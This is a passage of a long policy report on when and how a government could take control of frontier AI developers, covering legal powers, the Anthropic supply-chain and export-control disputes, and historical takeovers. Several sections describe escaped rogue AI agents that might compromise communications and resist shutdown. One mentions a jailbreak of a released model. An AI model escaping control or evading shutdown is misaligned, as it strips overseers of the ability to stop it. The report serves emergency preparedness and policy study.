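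A model might be so dangerous that even its developer's staff should not have it, for instance if it could design a pandemic virus. The government would then want to hold the weights itself, as it holds plutonium. It could take the files without taking the company. But the staff would still know how they made the model, and another developer might be only a few months behind. Seizing one company would therefore gain little time unless the government also restricted other developers.

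Officials would also have to find out whether the model was as capable as the company claimed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes six runs of an exercise in which a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support. The players had to judge whether the claim was true and how much time they had. A company might exaggerate what its model can do to get public money, or play it down to avoid a takeover.

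### A developer that runs out of money

By November 2026 a financial collapse seemed less remote. The chipmaker Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value before President Trump helped to restore its chief executive. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, said the government had in effect declared the company too big to fail. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) cites a 2010 explanation of the term by Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, who said that a disorderly failure of such a company would cost the economy far more than preventing it.

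AI companies depend on one another financially. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 that involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. The deals were linked to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Suppliers invest in their customers, who borrow to buy more from the suppliers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI computers, has about $50 billion of debt. In November, insuring that debt against default cost about 13 per cent of the insured amount per year. If CoreWeave failed, a healthy developer could lose some of the computers it rents, so the state might have to rescue CoreWeave rather than the developer.

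Horowitz, a conservative, opposes a bailout, and so do many on the left. Progressive House Democrats drafted a resolution under which Congress would refuse money or exceptional regulatory help to companies facing insolvency because of AI, and would help the people harmed instead (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). This would make investors bear their losses. But a developer's collapse could also cut off hospitals and public offices that use its models. Read literally, the resolution would rule out even a small loan to keep the service running while those users switched suppliers.

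A loan of that kind would not require a takeover. A bankrupt company can keep operating under a court's supervision while it renegotiates its debts. Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to run Claude for them, so a court-supervised developer in a similar position could stop training new models and keep selling access to its existing ones. State ownership would make sense if no private lender or buyer would keep an essential service going, and taxpayers should then get shares in return for their money.

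Critics also disagree about whether a bailout has already begun. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* says the bailout includes a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will power Microsoft's data centres. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse. Microsoft was not about to collapse, so the loan is more accurately called a subsidy.

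In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation and tax relief. One of their examples is the White House's call on 12 November for limits on companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Covert bailouts give the state no shares or control, although the public may bear the cost.

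### A developer that abuses its power

Suppose a chief executive used an unreleased model to spy on rivals or manipulate an election. A ban on releasing the model would not help, because he would already be using it internally. Somebody would have to cut off his access, preserve the records and remove the people who had helped him. Since managers could evade a simple order, temporary control makes more sense here than in most other emergencies. A court-appointed administrator would be safer than a minister. Permanent state ownership would give the model to politicians who might be tempted to use it in the same way.

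A government could also invent or exaggerate an abuse to seize a company it disliked. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive branch can already impose heavy sanctions on AI companies with no specific statute to limit it and no duty to publish its reasons. The institute fears that an administration could punish a developer for being "too woke". An independent judge of the evidence is therefore especially important in this kind of emergency.

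### What the state would be taking over

RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes a future in which the United States and selected partners seize control of AI computing, data centres, algorithms and talent, only some of which a single developer owns.

The weights are the easiest part to seize because they fit on a few disks, but the state would struggle to be sure it had every copy. A developer needs copies in many data centres to serve its customers, and business partners may have copies or rights of their own, as Microsoft does at OpenAI.

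Most of the compute belongs to other companies, so a state that took over Anthropic would inherit payments averaging nearly $200 million a day in the year to September 2027. It would have to keep paying or issue separate orders to the suppliers, and it could not simply give orders to data centres abroad. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also ask whether American developers' foreign subsidiaries and contractors would make it harder for the US government to shut down dangerous work.

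The staff can resign, and OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 just by threatening to. Many of them hold shares that a takeover could make worthless or impossible to sell. Customers can leave too. A programmer can switch to another model in minutes, but a hospital that has tested its procedures with one model may need months.

### The first three days

Suppose a developer's agents escape on a Sunday, its managers refuse to shut down the system that launched them, and the government takes over on Monday.

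Officials first have to secure the weights and the machines. They should serve their orders on the developer and its cloud suppliers at the same time, or somebody could copy or delete files in between. Engineers then block outgoing transfers, change the passwords and encryption keys, and save the records of what the agents did. These steps could fail if everyone who knows where the keys are has gone home, or if an employee leaves a hidden way in.

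The agents might also read the government's messages. Players in one of the RAND exercises thought rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, and asked for a separate secure channel. Barnett and Scher also ask whether officials would have several independent ways to shut off a data centre. Before Monday, the government would therefore need a list of sites, a clear chain of command, tested shutdown methods and its own team of AI engineers.

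On Tuesday officials have to decide what to keep running. If they switch off all the machines, they stop the agents running on them but also cut off the customers. In all four RAND exercises, players doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown, and wanted to know which systems to disconnect first. A register of critical customers, with a tested substitute service for each, would make the choice easier.

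The state also needs a plan for the staff by then. The key people are few enough for the state to pay them well, but money may not persuade researchers who object to working for the government. Some of the people who best understand the system may be foreigners without security clearances, and officials would have to choose between excluding them and trusting them.

By Wednesday suppliers want to know who will pay them, and the owners' lawyers are in court. Foreign governments want to know whether Washington now controls a service that their hospitals use. China might see the seizure as the start of a military project. Players in all the RAND exercises wanted a private channel to Beijing, which the two governments would have to set up before the crisis. The government also has to decide whether the developer should keep training its next model. If training continues, the emergency measure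 starts to become a state AI project.

Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes the response to such an incident (containing and neutralising the threat) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance). Most of the failures above come from poor preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the US government to improve its ability to predict AI progress, identify threats and write response plans. China took at least a formal step in September 2025, when its national cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

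### When should state control begin and end?

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into either level, because it began in a test but harmed a real company.

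The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a developer, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. These are predictions about what governments will do, and they make poor criteria for deciding whether a takeover is justified. A Chinese breakthrough, for example, would not be evidence that an American developer had done anything dangerous.

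Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. They want governments to build an "off switch" that could halt dangerous AI work worldwide, with several levels of intervention for different threats. Their agenda contains about 400 research questions and few answers. One question is what legal powers a president could use to halt AI development tomorrow. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think work could resume without a risk of catastrophe, which might take decades. This is a condition for restarting research, so a government could return a company to its owners long before then.

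The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* proposes stricter rules for state governors who declare an AI emergency. A technical body independent of the company would first have to confirm a specific kind of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The institute would bar governors from commandeering property, which would rule out most takeovers, but its time limits would suit a federal takeover too.

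The two proposals conflict over timing. Barnett and Scher want to act on warning signs, because a halt that comes too late is useless. The Cato Institute does not think a company's internal warning is enough without independent scrutiny. A government could reduce the conflict by requiring less evidence for measures that are easy to reverse. Stopping a model for three days by mistake loses the company some revenue, whereas after a mistaken takeover its best researchers may leave and never come back.

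The table applies this to the five emergencies. The conditions for ending control are inferred from the harm in each case, because the proposals above do not set them separately.

| Emergency | Usual measure | What could justify temporary control | When control could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents outside control | Order to stop them, keep records and share information | Managers refuse or fail to stop them | Outside experts confirm that the agents have stopped and the developer has fixed the cause |
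| Theft of weights | Order to secure the weights and warn likely targets | Managers refuse to protect the weights | The developer passes independent security tests |
| Model too dangerous for private hands | Ban on release; state custody of the weights if necessary | The company keeps rebuilding the model | Safeguards work, or the law sets permanent rules |
| Financial collapse | Court-supervised bankruptcy, with a short loan if necessary | No lender or buyer will keep an essential service running | A buyer takes over, or customers have moved |
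| Abuse of power | Court order to cut off access and preserve records | Managers took part in the abuse or are hiding it | A new board is in place and investigators have the evidence |

A temporary takeover is hardest to end when the emergency is a dangerous model, because the model may stay dangerous for years. If the state keeps renewing its temporary control, it becomes the owner in practice without having paid for the company. A fixed expiry date would force the legislature either to return the company under permanent safety rules or to vote openly to nationalise it.

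## What legal powers could a government use?

An American president has no general power to take over a company in an emergency. Every order to a developer must be authorized by a statute or the Constitution, and a judge can block one that isn't. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, then used two purchasing laws and export controls against the company. Anthropic's experience is therefore the best available evidence of how far existing powers extend.

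### The Defense Production Act

The act lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before any other customer's, if he considers this necessary for national defence. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the government used this power to keep medical masks from leaving the country. A priority order could put the Pentagon ahead of an AI developer's other customers, and an allocation order could reserve part of a cloud company's data centres for a government project.

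Another section of the act allows the government to demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to require reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, but a later president could issue a similar one.

These powers do not amount to ownership. The government has to pay for what it orders, and priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so the president can't use them to make researchers stay. Wilfully disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and only the prison term would deter the executives of a large developer. The 1950 act originally let the president requisition equipment, materials and the facilities for making them, but that power lapsed in 1953. It was one of several sections that Congress soon allowed to expire, according to The Conference Board, a business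 research group.

Anthropic said in a court petition that the Pentagon had insisted since September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

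Whether the act would have worked depends on what Hegseth would have ordered. If he had ordered the version of Claude the department already used, without the two contract terms, he could have argued that he was buying an existing product. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks. A model retrained to carry them out would be a new product, and the regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply.

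The government could answer that the act itself covers anyone "capable of" doing the work, and that it can rewrite its own regulations. It could also cite Trump's March 2020 order under the act requiring General Motors, which had never sold ventilators, to make them. General Motors had already agreed to build ventilators with a specialist company, so nobody tested that order in court. Anthropic could also argue that forcing its engineers to write new instructions for a model violates their freedom of speech. No court has decided whether the act can compel a company to change an AI model, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead of using the act.

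Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and those provisions lapsed in the autumn of 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, though they could arguably place new priority orders under contracts they had already signed. Congress later extended the act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions never expire, including one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order.

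A Senate draft of the next stopgap law moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) describes it as funding the government until 11 December and extending a broad range of programmes. He used the act on 22 October to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), which suggests that the final law kept the extension. A separate bill would renew the act for five years and amend it (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). Without renewal, a president facing an AI emergency after 11 December would lack most of these powers.

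### The supply-chain label

Two federal purchasing laws let officials exclude a supplier whose products they consider a security risk. One covers the Defense Department's sensitive computer systems and refers to sabotage by an "adversary". The other, passed in 2018, covers government purchases of information technology more widely and refers to sabotage by "any person". The Pentagon used both in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company.

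On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. Neither post cited a legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. But it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

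Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, had no evidence of a risk of sabotage and had denied it a fair hearing.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the designation under the older law on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim" and finds that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the difficulty commanders have in planning confidently around a product whose supplier reserves control over lawful uses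 of it.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the 2018 law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran. On 25 September it sided with the Pentagon and upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The majority also had "no quarrel" with the ruling in California, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson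 dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. By late November the designation under the 2018 law still stood but the one under the older law did not, so the ban applied only to Defense Department work.

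The label works as a boycott and does not let officials see a model's weights, appoint a manager or stop a training run. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that depended on military sales would be easier to pressure. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the Pentagon could make the same threat against any supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, as most frontier developers do.

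### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's regulations can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it, without first publishing a general rule.

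On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, three days earlier. It did not offer Mythos 5 to the general public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that several accounts called the order the first export control on specific AI models.

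Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Many customers share the same cloud service, and an account does not normally show its user's citizenship. An American bank's account might serve programmers of ten nationalities. Anthropic could have tried to check every user's citizenship, but any mistake might have broken the law, and checking that many people would have taken much longer than one evening.

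The government did not tell Anthropic exactly what worried it, but Anthropic understood that officials were concerned about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Two days earlier, a well-known figure had claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable 5. If the claim was right, a public model could have given people much of the cyberattack ability that Anthropic had tried to keep from them. That possibility is a serious reason to act quickly, but a weaker reason to treat users differently by nationality, since Americans can commit cyberattacks too.

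Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days before the mandatory export directive, Trump had signed an order that let the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agreed.

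The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after it imposed them. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government obtained these promises, which no statute required, because the company was losing sales every day.

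This was the fastest and strongest control that the US government exercised over a frontier developer in 2026. Companies also have few ways to resist export controls, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. Anthropic could have argued that a customer who receives answers from a model on an American server has not received the model, but the 30 June agreement left that question unresolved.

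Export controls would do much less to address a danger inside the company. A developer that could verify its users' citizenship could keep serving Americans, and its American staff could keep training a more dangerous model.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the law behind most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can use it to freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and to forbid transactions involving that property.

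Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could stop an AI developer from selling to a hostile state, or block a foreign investor from taking a stake in the company. In January 2021, Trump used the act to order rules that would make American cloud companies check who their foreign customers are. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the president could also freeze the thieves' American assets.

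The act does not authorise the president to seize an American company. The owner of frozen property keeps title to it. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign persons or countries that he finds took part. The older Trading with the Enemy Act allows the government to take enemy property in a declared war, but that would not cover an American-owned developer either.

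Government lawyers might argue that a developer with Gulf or Japanese shareholders is property in which foreigners have an interest under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That reading would extend the act to almost every large American company, and courts have recently resisted broad readings of it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The act also protects the exchange of information across borders. Judges relied on that protection in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and an AI company could argue that it also covers its models' answers.

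### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case on presidential seizures is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills under Sawyer's instructions.

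The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He returned the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president can take private property only if Congress or the Constitution has given him the power. Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not let him seize factories at home to keep production going. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

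Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts still use. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

| What Congress has done | How strong the president's position is |
|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | Strongest, because he has his own powers and those that Congress has given him |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" in which much depends on events |
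| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | Weakest, because he can rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit |

Jackson thought Truman's legal claim to seize the steel mills was the weakest kind a president can make, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with a strike and had declined to authorize seizure.

### The price of a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually set this compensation at the property's market value on the day of the taking. They base it on the owner's loss, not the government's gain.

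AI model weights probably count as property, even though they are only files. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay if it discloses them. But if the government copied a model's weights and kept them secret, the company would still have a working model and most of its business, so the government might owe much less than if it had taken the only copy or published the weights.

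If the state takes control temporarily, it normally owes something like a fair rent. It can also be liable for losses, as in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), where the government had to cover losses a mine incurred under its wartime control.

The government can often order a company to stop work without paying compensation. During the Second World War, it closed gold mines so that miners and equipment would go to more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. The government could rely on this case if it temporarily banned dangerous training runs. A permanent ban that destroyed nearly all of a company's value would be more vulnerable to a compensation claim, although courts are reluctant to award compensation when the state forbids something harmful.

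### An order to seize a trillion-dollar developer

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has broken no law. The president announces that foreign spies are about to steal its newest model. He orders the commerce secretary to take the model's weights and run the data centres, and orders the company's staff to keep working.

The president has no statute written for taking over an AI developer. The closest is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the only one of the two seizure laws from Truman's time that is still in force. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses or fails to deliver, he can take immediate possession of its plant and run it, with fair compensation. Government lawyers would have to persuade a court that a trained model is an "article". The president would also have to place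 a valid order and wait for a refusal, and in this case he has not ordered anything.

The president's order would probably fall into Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. Congress gave presidents a requisition power in 1950 and let it lapse three years later, and the Selective Service Act sets conditions that the president has ignored. The government's best reply is that Congress has never considered AI weights, so the order belongs in the "zone of twilight". A judge who saw convincing secret evidence of an imminent theft might accept that argument. It would be stronger if the order only put a guard on the servers than if it took control of the whole business, because the stated danger is theft.

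His chances would differ for each part of the order, and for the lesser measures he might try instead:

| Measure | Closest existing power | Main obstacle | What the state would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep foreigners from using the model | Export controls | May shut out Americans too | Probably nothing |
| Put government work first | Defense Production Act | Act needs renewal; unclear for a changed model | The contract price |
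| Stop all training | None that clearly applies | Congress has not authorised it | Probably nothing if temporary |
| Take the weights | Selective Service Act, doubtfully | Written for military supplies that a company fails to deliver | Market value, or less for a secret copy |
| Run the data centres | Selective Service Act, doubtfully | The same, and other companies own many of the sites | Fair rent, perhaps losses |
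| Make the staff keep working | None | Constitutional ban on forced labour | Wages, if they choose to stay |

The company would ask a judge to order the immediate return of its property. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit gave much weight to the military's wartime needs, but it weighed them against a limited financial loss. Here the company could lose everything, which makes a judge more likely to intervene.

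The timing still favours the government. The steel companies waited 55 days from the seizure to the Supreme Court's ruling, then got their mills back largely intact. Officials who seized an AI developer could copy its model weights on the first day. A court could later order them to delete every copy but would struggle to check that they had, and many of the researchers might have left before the ruling.

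If the US government lawfully and permanently seized a frontier AI company, compensation could approach $1 trillion, about a seventh of annual federal spending. The president could act before paying, since the owners can sue for the money afterwards. The two sides would argue over the price, because much of the company's value comes from investors' hopes for models it has not built yet. The government would owe what the company was worth the day before the takeover, even if the researchers then resigned.

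Temporary control would cost far less than permanent control. If a court set the rent at 8 per cent of the company's value a year, 90 days would cost about $20 billion. That rent would give the Treasury a strong reason to hand the company back, but it would not persuade a president who thought the model decisive in a war.

Courts have doubted whether the government owes owners compensation when an official seizes their property without legal authority, because the official was not legally acting for the state. This was one reason the Supreme Court let the steel companies seek the return of their mills at once instead of making them wait to claim damages. Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies without compensation would therefore probably fail, because a court would make the government pay for a lawful taking and return the proceeds of an unlawful one.

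### What a new law could add

Congress could move the president from Jackson's weakest category to his strongest by passing a statute. It did so for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. Owners of existing material received just compensation. The act also made much nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and allowed the death penalty for people who passed it on intending to injure the United States.

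An AI version of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could put the weights of the most dangerous models in state custody. But in 1946 the government already owned the plants and most of the material, because it had paid for the Manhattan Project, so Congress did not have to buy out companies worth trillions of dollars. Nuclear material is also easier to define than a dangerous model, and secrecy rules for AI methods would affect thousands of researchers who already publish and share them.

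The 1954 revision of the act, which let private companies own reactors, is a closer model for an emergency takeover. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the nuclear regulator can suspend the owners' licences, take back nuclear material and order that a reactor keep operating. The government must pay just compensation for any damage. Owners therefore know these terms in advance.

A similar AI statute could also settle matters that no current law covers. It could require cloud companies to follow a government administrator's instructions, set a formula for compensation, pay key staff to stay, and let an independent court review secret evidence within days. British and Dutch ministers already had statutory authority when they took control of companies in 2025. Congress would have to pass such a statute before a crisis or agree on a complicated law during one.

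The pending Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) relies instead on its forfeiture clause. Forfeiture for breaking the law is a penalty, and the government does not normally pay for property it acquires this way, so it could gain a developer worth $1 trillion without payment.

However, the Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court has held that a forfeiture is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence. A company would have a strong case against forfeiture if it went slightly over the bill's limit of 10^25 operations because an engineer miscounted, but a weak one if it secretly built a superintelligence.

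Forfeiture also cannot help when a developer has obeyed the law, such as when spies are about to steal the weights or a permitted model turns out to be dangerous. A threat to take everything may deter companies from breaking the ban, but it could also discourage them from reporting a breach they discover in their own laboratories. A scale of lesser penalties, with forfeiture reserved for deliberate breaches, would reduce that risk.

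### Special shares in China

The Chinese government can gain influence over a technology company without seizing it or using an emergency law. State bodies hold "special management shares", usually about 1 per cent, in Chinese subsidiaries of some large internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. A 1 per cent stake cannot win a shareholder vote, so the influence comes from the board seat and from the state's other powers over licences, funding and managers' careers. The US government's golden share in US Steel has some of the same effect, but an American company that refuses to issue one can go to court with a fair chance of winning, while a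 Chinese company has little prospect of stopping Beijing that way.

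## What do earlier emergency takeovers show?

Governments have often taken control of private companies in wars and financial crises. Five cases are useful for comparison: the American railways and telephones in the First World War, the British bank Northern Rock in 2008, the steelmaker British Steel in 2025, and the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia later that year. The Manhattan Project did not take over an existing industry, but it is also worth comparing because people often propose it as a model for AI.

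### Railways and telephones in the First World War

By December 1917, freight cars full of war supplies had jammed the railways of the eastern United States, partly because too few ships were available to carry the goods to Europe. Government agencies had marked so much freight as urgent that the railways could no longer use the label to decide what to move first. The companies tried to coordinate, but they were competitors, and the law limited how far they could share traffic and revenue.

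President Wilson announced a takeover of the railways on 26 December 1917, and it began two days later. A 1916 law let him take control of transport in wartime. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, sent freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track, pooled the companies' freight cars, and made many shippers show that somebody could unload their goods on arrival. In 1918 McAdoo replaced the railways' presidents with federal managers, but most of them came from the same companies.

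Traffic recovered. The owners kept their shares, and Congress guaranteed them roughly their average annual income for the three years to June 1917. Wages and other costs rose faster than freight charges, so the takeover cost taxpayers more than $1 billion. McAdoo wanted to keep control for another five years, but Congress refused. The railways went back to their owners on 1 March 1920, nearly 16 months after the armistice.

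The US government then took over the telephone and telegraph companies on 1 August 1918. Telegraph workers had threatened to strike, and Congress had authorised a takeover in July. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted the Post Office to own the network since well before the war. He kept most managers, including those at AT&T, the largest telephone company, but removed the head of a telegraph company who resisted his orders.

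Burleson also raised telephone charges above what state regulators allowed, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so, so AT&T gained something from the takeover. An American AI developer might gain similarly if federal control freed it from state AI laws. The government lost about $13 million on the telephone and telegraph companies. It returned them on 31 July 1919, after a year of control and more than eight months after the fighting had stopped.

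### The Manhattan Project

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The army took over the work in the summer of 1942 under wartime powers. It paid companies and universities to create an atomic industry because there was none to seize. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California ran Los Alamos. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, tested a bomb in July 1945 and had cost about $2 billion by the end of that year.

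Control never passed to private owners. The Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, and contractors continued to run the plants.

When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, nobody had a working bomb or customers for one. A state AI project would start when private companies already have frontier models, the people who know how to build them and hundreds of millions of users. The Manhattan Project's security record is also discouraging. Despite guards, censorship and rules that kept most workers from knowing the purpose of their work, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs passed on a design in meetings with a courier, but an employee with access to a model's weights could steal the finished product.

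### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that depended on short-term loans from other financial institutions. When they stopped lending in 2007, it asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government guaranteed their deposits and spent five months looking for a private buyer, but rejected the final bids as poor value for taxpayers.

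British ministers announced the nationalisation of Northern Rock on 17 February 2008. Parliament passed a law in three days, and the state took ownership of the shares on 22 February. The law also let the government take over other failing banks, but that power expired after a year. Ron Sandler, a former insurance executive, became chairman, and most of the staff stayed.

The law required an independent valuer to assume that the bank had no state support and was already in administration, a form of insolvency. He therefore valued the shares at nothing, and the shareholders lost their challenges in the British courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. The owners of an AI developer that depended on public loans would have reason to worry about a similar law.

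The government called its ownership temporary but set no end date. It sold the healthy part of Northern Rock to Virgin Money in a deal that closed on 1 January 2012, almost four years after nationalisation, and needed several more years to dispose of the remaining mortgages. The National Audit Office estimated in 2012 that taxpayers would lose about £2 billion.

The danger at Northern Rock was a loss of confidence, so money and a credible Treasury guarantee could stop the run. That makes it a good precedent for an AI developer that runs out of cash, but almost useless for one whose agents have escaped, because a guarantee would not contain them.

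### British Steel

British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, said in March 2025 that the company was losing about £700,000 a day and might close its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in northern England. These were the last in Britain to make steel from raw materials. Jingye then stopped buying enough coal and iron ore to keep them running. Letting a blast furnace cool completely can damage it and make it very expensive to restart, so the government had weeks at most to act.

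Parliament met during its recess on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed an emergency law the same day. The law let ministers direct British Steel to keep its furnaces running and made disobedience a crime, but Jingye still owned the shares. Officials found raw materials and the government paid for them. Allan Bell, already a British Steel executive, soon became interim chief executive. By the end of the year, the government had provided more than £200 million.

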